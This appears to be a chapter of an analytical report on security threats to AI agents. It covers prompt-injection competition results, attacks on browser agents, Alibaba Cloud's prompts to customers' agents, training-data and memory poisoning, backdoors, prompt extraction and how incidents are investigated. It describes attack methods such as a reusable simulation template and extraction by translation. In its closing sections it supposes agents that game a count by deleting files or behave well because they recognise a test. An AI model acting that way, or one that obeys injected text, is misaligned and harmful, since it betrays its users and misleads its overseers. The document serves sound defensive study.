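*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 challenge, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect attacks 27.1 per cent. The difference was largest when the goal was a forbidden action, with success rates of 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. This suggests that the models had learned to resist malicious instructions from users better than those in documents. The comparison is rough, since participants chose their own methods and one category had no indirect attacks.

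All 22 models eventually failed in every kind of scenario. The researchers then selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that were not among the original 22. A single attempt produced a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models.

The Arena covered only indirect injection. In 34 of its 41 scenarios, it also made attacks harder by counting them only if a judge found no sign of them in the agent's final message. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent email. An injection in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

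Such an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the harmful action and then hides it, so the success rate is the product of the rates for these two steps. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 per cent of attacks and hid it in about 53 per cent of those cases. Its success rate of about 8.5 per cent was the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5 per cent, because it seldom carried out the action and hid it in only about a quarter of the cases when it did.

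Even so, participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The rate of successful attacks stayed roughly constant during the competition, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3 per cent of the attempts that used it. This agrees with the experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which a passage's wording outweighed its role tags. But the organisers had turned off reasoning in most of the models, and the strategy may work differently when it is on.

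Attacks that worked on strong models tended to work on weaker ones too. The 44 selected attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which tells the agent that it is in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the office assistant uses.

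More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Across models, the correlation between scores on a science test and the attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar test scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. A developer's training methods seem to matter more.

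The 27.1 per cent from the first competition isn't directly comparable with the much lower rates from the second, so the difference doesn't show that agents became safer within a year. The Arena required concealment, used other scenarios and divided successes by individual attempts, while the earlier challenge divided them by user sessions. The raw totals in the table give 3.4 per cent for the first competition and 3.2 per cent for the second, though the first figure also includes direct attacks.

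A fairer test uses the same attacks on an older and a newer model. The selected Arena attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 16 per cent. Part of this difference may arise because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. In the Arena, the attackers saw the conversation, knew exactly which tool call they needed and could retry after a failure. The stranger who writes to the architecture practice has none of these advantages. But the Arena gave the agent only one turn, so attackers couldn't send a harmless email first and build on the reply. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the complete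 agents that companies sell.

### Attacks on products in 2026

Products have already proved vulnerable outside competitions. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four new attacks by four research teams in about ten days of July. One was the email attack by Zhang and colleagues. Another, by the security firm Manifold, targeted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser.

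Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks. Manifold found that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the other extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai. Constantin writes, less precisely, that any extension could do this. In the default mode, the user also has to approve the task, but users can switch this protection off.

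Anthropic had restricted other extensions to the fixed list of tasks in May, after an earlier attack in which an extension could send Claude any request. Eight versions later, fake clicks could still trigger those tasks.

In all four July attacks, the agent acted on material without establishing where it came from, and Constantin thinks they all exploit the same flaw. Manifold's attack differs from the others, though, because it does not depend on the model mistaking data for instructions. The extension's ordinary software does not check where the click came from, so the model receives what looks like a genuine request from its user. TechRadar reports that the attack worked with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. Better training would therefore not fix the problem, but a few lines of code that check the click might.

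Other browsers have had similar problems. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, July 2026) reports that four of seven popular AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that got the agent to hand over personal data. In September, researchers showed that a single extension could take over the AI features of five products, including Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and in some demonstrations could reach files and sensors (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026). In both this case and Manifold's, the user must have a malicious extension installed, which is much harder for an attacker to arrange than sending an email.

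These were demonstrations by researchers, who usually tell the developer before they publish. Businesses have used related methods for profit. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant advertising in an assistant's memory. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. Such tools let people without much skill reuse wording that somebody else has found, as the Arena's participants did with the simulation template. The number of tools does not measure how much criminals have stolen with them.

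### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending instructions to its customers' agents. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), ordinary requests began to fail after about an hour. Some error messages contained a long English text with instructions for the agent to send back information before it could continue.

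The text asked for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the user's email address for software projects and the location of the project's code. It also asked about the agent's model, task, instructions, limits and available tools. The developer noted that his requests required none of this information, and he did not provide it.

He also checked for tampering with the connection by repeating the request with a different program that verified the server's certificate, and the same text came back from Alibaba Cloud's own address. The text appeared only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. He ran these checks only on his own computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts.

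In a statement on the social network Weibo, the company described them as a defence. It said that a user's agent had triggered an anti-abuse rule by making very frequent requests, and that the prompt was meant to help separate suspicious traffic from normal use. The company promised to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop using prompts as a countermeasure. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer could trigger the text with a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account, but neither he nor the company has shown this.

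Alibaba Cloud has a legitimate interest in stopping abuse, and it could have blocked the requests or asked the customer for an explanation. Instead, it asked his agent and presented the questions as a technical requirement. This was a deliberate attempt to get an agent to reveal what its principals had not agreed to share, so it was an external attack by the definition used here, even if the company only wanted to protect itself. The certificate and the sender were genuine, so an agent that checks only where a message comes from would have found nothing wrong. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether any agent sent the information.

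## Attacks on what the agent has learned and stored

Alibaba Cloud's text could influence a customer's agent only while the text was in the prompt. Poisoning lasts longer because the attacker corrupts something that affects how the agent handles later tasks, such as its training data, weights or stored notes. Poisoning is an external attack because an attacker outside the agent causes it, even though the resulting fault is inside the agent and may look accidental.

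### Training on poisoned data

Let D be a clean training set of N pairs, each with an input xᵢ and the output yᵢ that the model should learn to give. An attacker adds a change δᵢ to some of the inputs, which turns D into a poisoned set D̃. Training then searches for the parameters θ (the model's weights) with the lowest loss L, a measure of how badly the model's outputs fit the data:

θ\* = argmin over θ of L(D̃; θ)

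The developer's own training puts the fault in the weights, so the attacker never has to touch them. Liu and colleagues measure the effect as ‖θ\* − θ_clean‖, the distance between the resulting parameters and those that clean data would have produced.

A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger t is present. Its success is the share of inputs x for which the model f gives an output the attacker wants once the trigger is added:

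B(t) = E over x of I{ f(x ⊕ t; θ\*) ∈ Y_malicious }

Here I is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not, and E is the average.

A small example is a model that only decides what to do with invoices above €1,000. Its two parameters are the probability that it pays without asking the director when a certain odd phrase is absent from the invoice, and the same probability when the phrase is present. The training set contains 1,000 invoices, two of which happen to include the phrase. The right answer is always to ask, so both parameters are 0 after clean training.

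A stranger now gets 18 more examples into the set, all with the phrase and all marked "pay". For a model this simple, the parameters that minimise the usual loss are the shares of training examples marked "pay". The first parameter stays at 0 and the second rises to 18/20, so the distance from the clean parameters is 0.9 and B(t) is 90 per cent. The company won't notice the change if it tests the model only on invoices without the phrase.

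The poisoned examples make up 1.8 per cent of this training set. If the company adds 9,000 clean invoices, none with the phrase, the poisoned share falls to 0.18 per cent, but the second parameter is still 0.9. In this model, only clean data that includes the trigger weakens the backdoor, and an attacker can choose a phrase that hardly anyone uses.

Neither measure is enough alone. A model that pays nine invoices in ten with or without the trigger phrase would also have a B(t) of 90 per cent, so testers must check its behaviour without the phrase too. The distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm, since two training runs on the same clean data can end with quite different weights.

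### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data (the huge collections of text that models first learn from) usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. This made attacks on large models look impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The study was a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

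They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. Including repeats and some variations in the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models.

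The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every size of model, even though the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If an attacker had to supply 0.1 per cent of that data, they would need about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, but could not be sure that a developer would collect them and keep them after filtering.

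The planted behaviour was limited to gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. An assistant that talks nonsense after a rare phrase is far less dangerous than one that pays a stranger. The researchers leave open whether a more complex backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take harmful actions in certain situations, would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

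The same team planted a more worrying backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to get than putting text on the public web. An attacker might get it by working for a contractor that writes the examples.

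### Clean data can strengthen the poison

In those experiments, clean data did little to change the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor appeared only after clean data was added.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B always to answer in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

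Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Without clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned ones produced at most 4 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can link German to either the number task or the name Michael, since every poisoned example contains both. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, because the task shapes the whole prompt and the name is only one word. This link has no visible effect on ordinary questions, which do not involve continuing lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without any German influence, which makes the name the better explanation for the German.

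They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

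L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

while adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) gives

L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. This matches the experiment, in which the copy produced no German when general instruction data replaced all the clean lists. The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. It does not account for a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

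The invoice example came out differently because its model had a separate parameter for the trigger and could not link the payments to anything else.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, paired with a prompt that asked it only to satisfy the grading script. This technique, the inoculation prompting described earlier, is meant to keep the bad habit from spreading. After training on these examples alone, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four fifths of the examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under the inoculation prompt but was 4.5 per cent under the normal one. The inoculation prompt had become a trigger, and a developer could create one this way without any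 attacker.

These experiments only fine-tuned small language models, so it is unclear whether pretraining has the same effect. They do show that the software company could buy 5,000 examples from a supplier, find nothing wrong when it trains a test model on them alone, and still create a backdoor by mixing them with its own examples. Training data can also pass a safety screen of its content and still make a small research model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

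An attacker who can change a model's weights directly doesn't need to get past data screening. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide such changes in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a model to specialise it.

### A false note from one session to the next

Attacks on stored text began with document collections. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. PoisonedRAG planted texts in such a collection so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. AgentPoison, described earlier, extended the idea to an agent's memory.

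*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises AgentPoison and similar attacks as impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the memory store or to the agent itself. An outsider who could edit the office assistant's notes would already have broken into the firm's systems. More recent attacks need only an email or web page that the agent will read, which can add a false note to the store through indirect prompt injection.

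*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. An example from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, fits the office assistant well:

1. **Writing.** On Monday, the office manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One email falsely presents it as the firm's preference to send a copy of every outgoing invoice to a certain address. At the end of the session, the assistant saves this as a note.
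2. **Retrieval.** Three weeks later, the office manager asks the assistant to send an invoice to a client. The harness searches the notes for anything about outgoing invoices, finds the false preference and puts it in the prompt.
3. **Use.** The model follows what looks like the firm's own rule and sends a copy to the stranger.

If the assistant had no memory, the email could have exposed at most the invoices handled on Monday. The note lets the stranger receive every later invoice without sending anything else, even if the office manager has deleted the email.

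The attack can fail at any of these steps. In the first step, the memory system selects what to keep and often rewrites it, so the planted text must survive in a form that a later search will still find. *MemPoison* (2026) identifies this as a problem that earlier attacks had largely avoided.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write notes to its memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, even when the request comes from a web page. It may follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems important. When a conversation grows too long and the agent compacts it into a summary, the summary may include a claim from an untrusted source, especially if the claim appears several times. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill, and any harmful step in the task becomes part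 of that skill. An agent that refines its own skills may then treat each run without an error as confirmation that the skill works.

However a note gets written, the agent typically stores it without checking it after the decision to save, and without keeping a reliable record of where it came from. The model later receives the note as something the agent already knew.

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and another personal agent, Hermes, with the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The harmful instruction got into memory in 34 per cent of the tests on OpenClaw and 67 per cent on Hermes. When it did, it influenced a later session 17 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 65 per cent on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on Hermes. Dash and colleagues call the first rate the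 "attack success rate", although it measures only whether the agent saved the instruction.

Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves notes more freely and puts them into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks up its notes only when the model requests a search. The gap was widest for false statements presented as ordinary facts, which entered memory in 65 per cent of the tests on Hermes and 8 per cent of those on OpenClaw. Even so, the email attack by Zhang and colleagues described earlier succeeded against OpenClaw in most cases.

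### How memory design changes the result

*MemoryDojo* follows a single planted text through longer series of tasks and compares five memory systems. The researchers placed the text in one tool result during the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work in areas such as banking and travel. For the results below, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and another model had first refined the text's wording for each memory system.

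| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the poison | Share of those in which it acted on it | All later tasks in which it acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 93% | 47% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | Memory in several layers | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 72% | 29% | 21% |
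| Memora | Linked facts and whole episodes | 93% | 32% | 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so a system can do well by rarely retrieving the poison or by rarely leading the agent to act on it. Graphiti stored at least part of the poison in every run, but the agent seldom retrieved it. This may be partly because Graphiti keeps whole episodes but returns only short facts about relations, which can leave out the planted instruction. Graphiti and Mem0 both had rates of about 8 per cent in an earlier round without refined wording. With refined wording, Mem0's rate rose to 21 per cent and Graphiti's to 9 per cent.

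The agents in the table had little else in memory. In another test, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The agent then acted on the poison in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta, which had the highest rate in the table. Letta always keeps a small core of its memory in the prompt, and the researchers suggest that older notes may have kept the poison out of that core.

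Poison that affects few tasks can still do damage over time. With Memora, the rate per task was 5.3 per cent, but the agent acted on the poison at least once in 45 per cent of its runs. If a firm used its assistant for years, the assistant would have many more chances to act on a false note.

A poisoned memory can also lead the agent to store more entries that support it. If the office assistant sends an invoice to the stranger and saves a note of having done so, its next search may find both the false preference and an apparent precedent for it. In A-MEM, 63 per cent of the retrievals that contained refined poison included at least one such later entry. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes make an instruction look more established.

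### Poisoned weights and poisoned notes

| | Poisoned weights | Poisoned notes |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A way into the training data, or the weights themselves | Something the agent will read and save, such as an email |
| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the model | Usually one user or firm |
| Persistence | Lasts across sessions; further training on clean data may weaken it | Lasts until someone deletes the note, though newer notes can crowd it out |
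| Detection | Hard without knowing the trigger | People can read the notes, but a false one may look ordinary |
| Repair | Retrain the model or replace it | Delete the note and its copies |

The notes stored by a firm's office assistant are the easier target for an attacker who wants to harm that particular firm. The attacker needs only the assistant's email address and can tailor a false note to the way the firm works. A backdoor suits an attacker who wants to reach many users and can wait months for a developer to train and release a model.

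People can inspect notes much more easily than weights, which are billions of numbers with no readable meaning. But they can't tell whether a note is true just by reading it. If a note gives a false account number for Brandt, the director will notice only if she compares it with another source.

Automatic detectors have the same difficulty. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on texts used to poison memory. The most accurate caught 84 per cent of texts with telltale signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5 per cent of those that read like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not raise its overall detection rate.

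Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Deleting a false note takes seconds, but the firm first has to find it and everything in later notes that came from it. Replacing the model would remove a backdoor in the weights but not the false notes, because the harness would pass them to the new model.

### Recovering training data

External attackers can also try to make an agent reveal information it should not. Models memorise part of their training data, so information in the weights may leak.

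In membership inference, the attacker already has a piece of text and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The text might be a patient's record, and the model a health chatbot. Let g(x; θ) be the attacker's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the text x was in the training data. The attacker concludes that it was if

g(x; θ) > η

for some threshold η. This exploits a model's tendency to be more confident about text it has trained on than about similar text it has never encountered. A common phrase also gets high confidence, even if the particular document is new, so better attacks adjust for how predictable the text would be anyway.

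A positive result can be misleading when few of the candidates are in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests the records of 1,000 patients, ten of which were used to train the model. The test correctly identifies eight of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only eight of the roughly 58 flagged records, or 14 per cent, were in the training data. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer records but also miss more of the ten.

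Data extraction is harder because the attacker doesn't have the text and wants the model to produce it. Liu and colleagues describe this as a search for the text x that the model has most likely memorised:

x\* = argmax over x of p(x | f(x; θ))

Because an attacker can't try every possible text, a common method is to give the model the beginning of a document and let it continue. This works if the model has memorized the passage well enough to repeat it. According to research that Liu and colleagues cite, an attacker can extract more training data if the model is larger, if the data contains duplicates, and if the prompt supplies more context. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages is therefore easier to extract than one that appears once. Other work they cite found that researchers had underestimated the danger, because a real attacker can vary the prompt and compare several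 versions of a model.

### Stealing prompts and notes

The agent's current prompt may also contain secrets. A competitor of the software company might want the office assistant's standing instructions in order to copy the product. A criminal might want them in order to learn which payments need approval. Liu and colleagues write the theft of a hidden prompt p as a search for the one that best explains the observed output y:

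p\* = argmax over p of p(p | y; θ)

The simplest method is to get the model to repeat its instructions. This works because the model receives its input as the single stream of text described earlier and can copy any part of it, including parts the user never sees. A developer can filter out answers that contain the instructions word for word, but the attacker can then ask for a translation. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which translation and other methods extracted hidden instructions from 11 models with high success rates.

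The formula also covers an attacker who sees only ordinary answers, because these depend on the prompt and so carry information about it. If the assistant refuses every payment above €1,000 and accepts every one below, an outsider who sees enough of its decisions can infer the rule. An attacker who obtains the answers given to another user can use similar methods to reconstruct what that user asked.

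The InputSnatch attack relies on timing. Providers save computation by keeping the results for text the model has already processed, so a request that begins the same way as an earlier one gets a faster answer. An attacker can measure the delays to test guesses about another person's input. The weakness is in the software that runs the model, so training the model to keep secrets would not help.

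Stored notes become vulnerable when the harness retrieves them and adds them to the prompt. The search selects notes for their relevance to the request and does not necessarily consider who will receive the answer. An outsider may therefore learn what a note says by asking a question that matches it, without a trigger or hidden instruction. Suppose the office assistant also answers routine questions from outside the practice, and one of Brandt's competitors emails to ask what the practice usually pays for printer repairs. The search finds Brandt's quote of €480, the harness adds it to the prompt, and the model may include it in the reply.

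## Cases that are both, and how to tell the cause of a harmful act

When Brandt's competitor learns the €480 quote simply by asking for it, the assistant seems more at fault than the competitor. Some people go further and argue that every external attack is really an internal failure:

1. An attack succeeds only if the agent does something its principals would not want.
2. An agent that does such a thing has a defect.
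3. The defect is therefore the real threat, and the attacker only exposes it.

If this were right, developers could look for defects and forget about attackers.

The claim about what principals want is true almost by definition, but it is ambiguous. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker adds an item, and the agent carries it out. The user would not have wanted this, but she did tell the agent to do whatever the list contained, so it is hard to call the agent's obedience a defect. The paper excludes such cases from what its defence is meant to stop.

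Falsified data cause a similar problem, because even an assistant that reasons perfectly will overpay if an attacker has raised the price on Brandt's website. A better assistant might have phoned Brandt to check, but one that phoned about every price would be useless.

### The confused deputy

Sometimes the defect lies outside the program that does the harm. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote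 the records.

In Hardy's view, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He finds no faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote to the file the customer named was correct when Tymshare wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because some customers might have legitimate reasons to write to that directory and it held other sensitive files.

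His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output. A customer with no right to the billing records could not supply a capability for them.

All attacks count as internal failures only if the agent is extended to include whatever went wrong. Someone who holds this view can say that the permission was part of the system, so the defect was internal. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) does trace the insecurity of agents to the whole system, in which weak isolation lets a vulnerability in one layer spread to others. But to cover the altered price, the agent would have to include Brandt's website, and "internal" would then mean very little.

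### Whether system design can remove the risk

Unlike the compiler, a language model that mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction has a defect of its own. The comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, bears on whether that defect can be repaired. Language models lack the safeguard that solved this problem for databases, so David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

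Developers can mark outside text as data or train a model to ignore instructions in it, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. David C also worries about timing. Many websites adopted SQL databases before they had protection against injection, and better defaults made such attacks rare only after about a decade of break-ins.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, proposes Hardy's remedy for agents too. Suppose the office manager's request gives the assistant a capability to pay up to €480 into Brandt's known account, and no other power to pay. Even if a stranger's email then confused the model completely, the assistant could not send the stranger any money. This remedy is more than a stricter list of permissions, because Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proved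 that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

CaMeL, another design, makes the agent's plan before any outside content can influence it. In tests by He and colleagues, none of their standard attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but its performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 20 per cent and it used about five times as many tokens.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. David C also recommends limiting what the system can do, and points to the research behind CaMeL. He likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, though, this rule would stop the assistant from paying Brandt after reading Brandt's invoice, because Brandt has no access to the firm's bank account.

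Capabilities also work best when the task is narrow. If the office manager asks the assistant to "deal with the morning's invoices", the assistant needs capabilities for several accounts, and a confused model may choose the wrong one. Hardy's compiler would not make that mistake, because its code sets which capability it uses for each output. Good design can remove the risk from some tasks, but in open-ended tasks it mostly limits the damage.

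### A weakness that nobody exploits

Even when an agent clearly has a defect, the threat also depends on how often attackers try to exploit it. Suppose a crafted email has a 2 per cent chance of making the assistant pay a stranger €950, for an expected loss of €19 per email. A firm that receives 100 such emails a month can expect to lose €1,900, while a firm that uses the same assistant but receives none loses nothing. Catching the sender would reduce the threat without changing the assistant.

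The argument is right that the defect is the part the software company can work on, since the company cannot arrest anyone. A repair also protects its customers from attackers it has never heard of. These are good reasons to look for defects, but they do not make the attacker irrelevant.

### Do internal failures need an outside trigger?

The opposite argument is that internal failures are really external, because an agent does nothing without input. For example, an agent can misread an invoice only if someone sends one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes such inputs in a method for investigating accidents. System factors, such as training data or scaffolding (the paper's term for the harness), make an agent prone to fail. Contextual factors, such as an unclear request or a malicious web page, trigger the failure. Cognitive errors are the immediate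 flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Every failure has a context, but an input that triggers a failure is an attack only if someone chose it for its effect on the assistant. Nobody chose the misread invoice for that reason. Blocking its sender would not stop the assistant from misreading invoices from other senders.

Some failures do not depend on a particular feature of the input. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a correct payment in one run and a wrong one in the next. Because the invoice is the same in both runs, it cannot explain the difference.

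Ezell and colleagues accept that the distinction between system and context is not always clear. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. They advise investigators to classify such a factor in whichever way best helps them find a fix.

### Four agents delete the same folder

Suppose four architecture practices each use an office assistant. On the same morning, each office manager asks for the duplicates to be removed from the folder of unpaid invoices. Each assistant reads the morning's mail, deletes the entire folder and reports that it has finished. The logs show the same tool call, but the causes differ:

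- The misreading agent took the request to mean that it should empty the folder.
- The gaming agent learned in training to keep the number of unpaid invoices low, and deleting the folder reduced it to zero.
- The injected agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email.
- The backdoored agent runs on a model that somebody tampered with, and an email happened to contain the trigger phrase.

The first two deletions are intrinsic failures, and the others are external attacks. The tool call alone cannot distinguish them. As *AgentSentry* (2026) points out, the same action may continue the user's task or come from outside influence. Asking the agent is not much better, because He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can invent a justification. Investigators can instead restore a copy of the folder, change one thing and run the task again. Ideally, they would get these results:

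| Change | Misreading agent | Gaming agent | Injected agent | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect email | Still deletes | Still deletes | Stops | Stops |
| Make the request unmistakable | Stops | Still deletes | Still deletes | Still deletes |
| Count deleted invoices as unpaid | Still deletes | Stops | Still deletes | Still deletes |
| Swap the model | May stop | Stops, unless the new model learned the same habit | May still delete | Stops, unless the new model has the same backdoor |

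#### Rerunning without the email

*CausalArmor* (2026) gives a formula for the influence of one part of the prompt. Let C be the whole prompt, X the part in question and Y the delete call. Then

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose the injected agent has a 60 per cent chance of making the call when given the whole prompt, 0.2 per cent without the email and 50 per cent without the office manager's request. The email's influence is ln(0.6/0.002), or about 5.7, and the request's is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2. For the misreading agent, the request's influence should be large and the email's close to zero. *CausalArmor* treats a shift in influence from the user's request to one untrusted passage as a sign of injection.

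The test can miss an injection if two emails contain the same instruction. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the agent still deletes the folder and both emails appear harmless.

The test can also raise a false alarm. If the email contained a fact that the agent needed for the task, removing it changes the agent's behaviour for an innocent reason. He and colleagues therefore weaken the commands in outside content and try to keep the facts, but if they weaken the commands too little, the injection still works. The second run may also diverge early for unrelated reasons, so they replay the original history up to the call they are testing. Attackers who knew how the test worked still beat it in 6.6 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5.

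*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) instead compares runs in which the content is the same and only its authority changes. Investigators could have the office manager authorise the email's instructions in one run and ask only for a summary in another. If the agent deletes the folder both times, it is treating data as an instruction.

Removing the email also stops the backdoored agent, which makes a backdoor look like an injection. To tell them apart, investigators can put the suspected trigger phrase into a harmless sentence and run the agent again. If they have guessed the right phrase, the backdoored agent should still delete the folder, while the injected agent should not.

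#### Repeating and rewording the task

The agent may misread the request only rarely, so a short series of runs without a deletion does not rule out misreading as the cause. If the agent misreads the request in 2 per cent of runs, the probability of no deletion in 20 repetitions is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. Investigators would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one deletion.

Repeated deletion does not prove that the agent misread the request, since an agent gaming the count may also delete the folder every time. A clear fall in deletions when the request says "keep one copy of every invoice" is better evidence of a misreading. It is not conclusive, because a gaming agent might obey an explicit limit and look for another way to lower the count.

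#### Changing the objective or the training

The gaming agent should leave the folder alone if deleting it no longer improves the count. But training may have made deletion a habit that continues without any benefit, and an agent may also behave well because it recognises the test.

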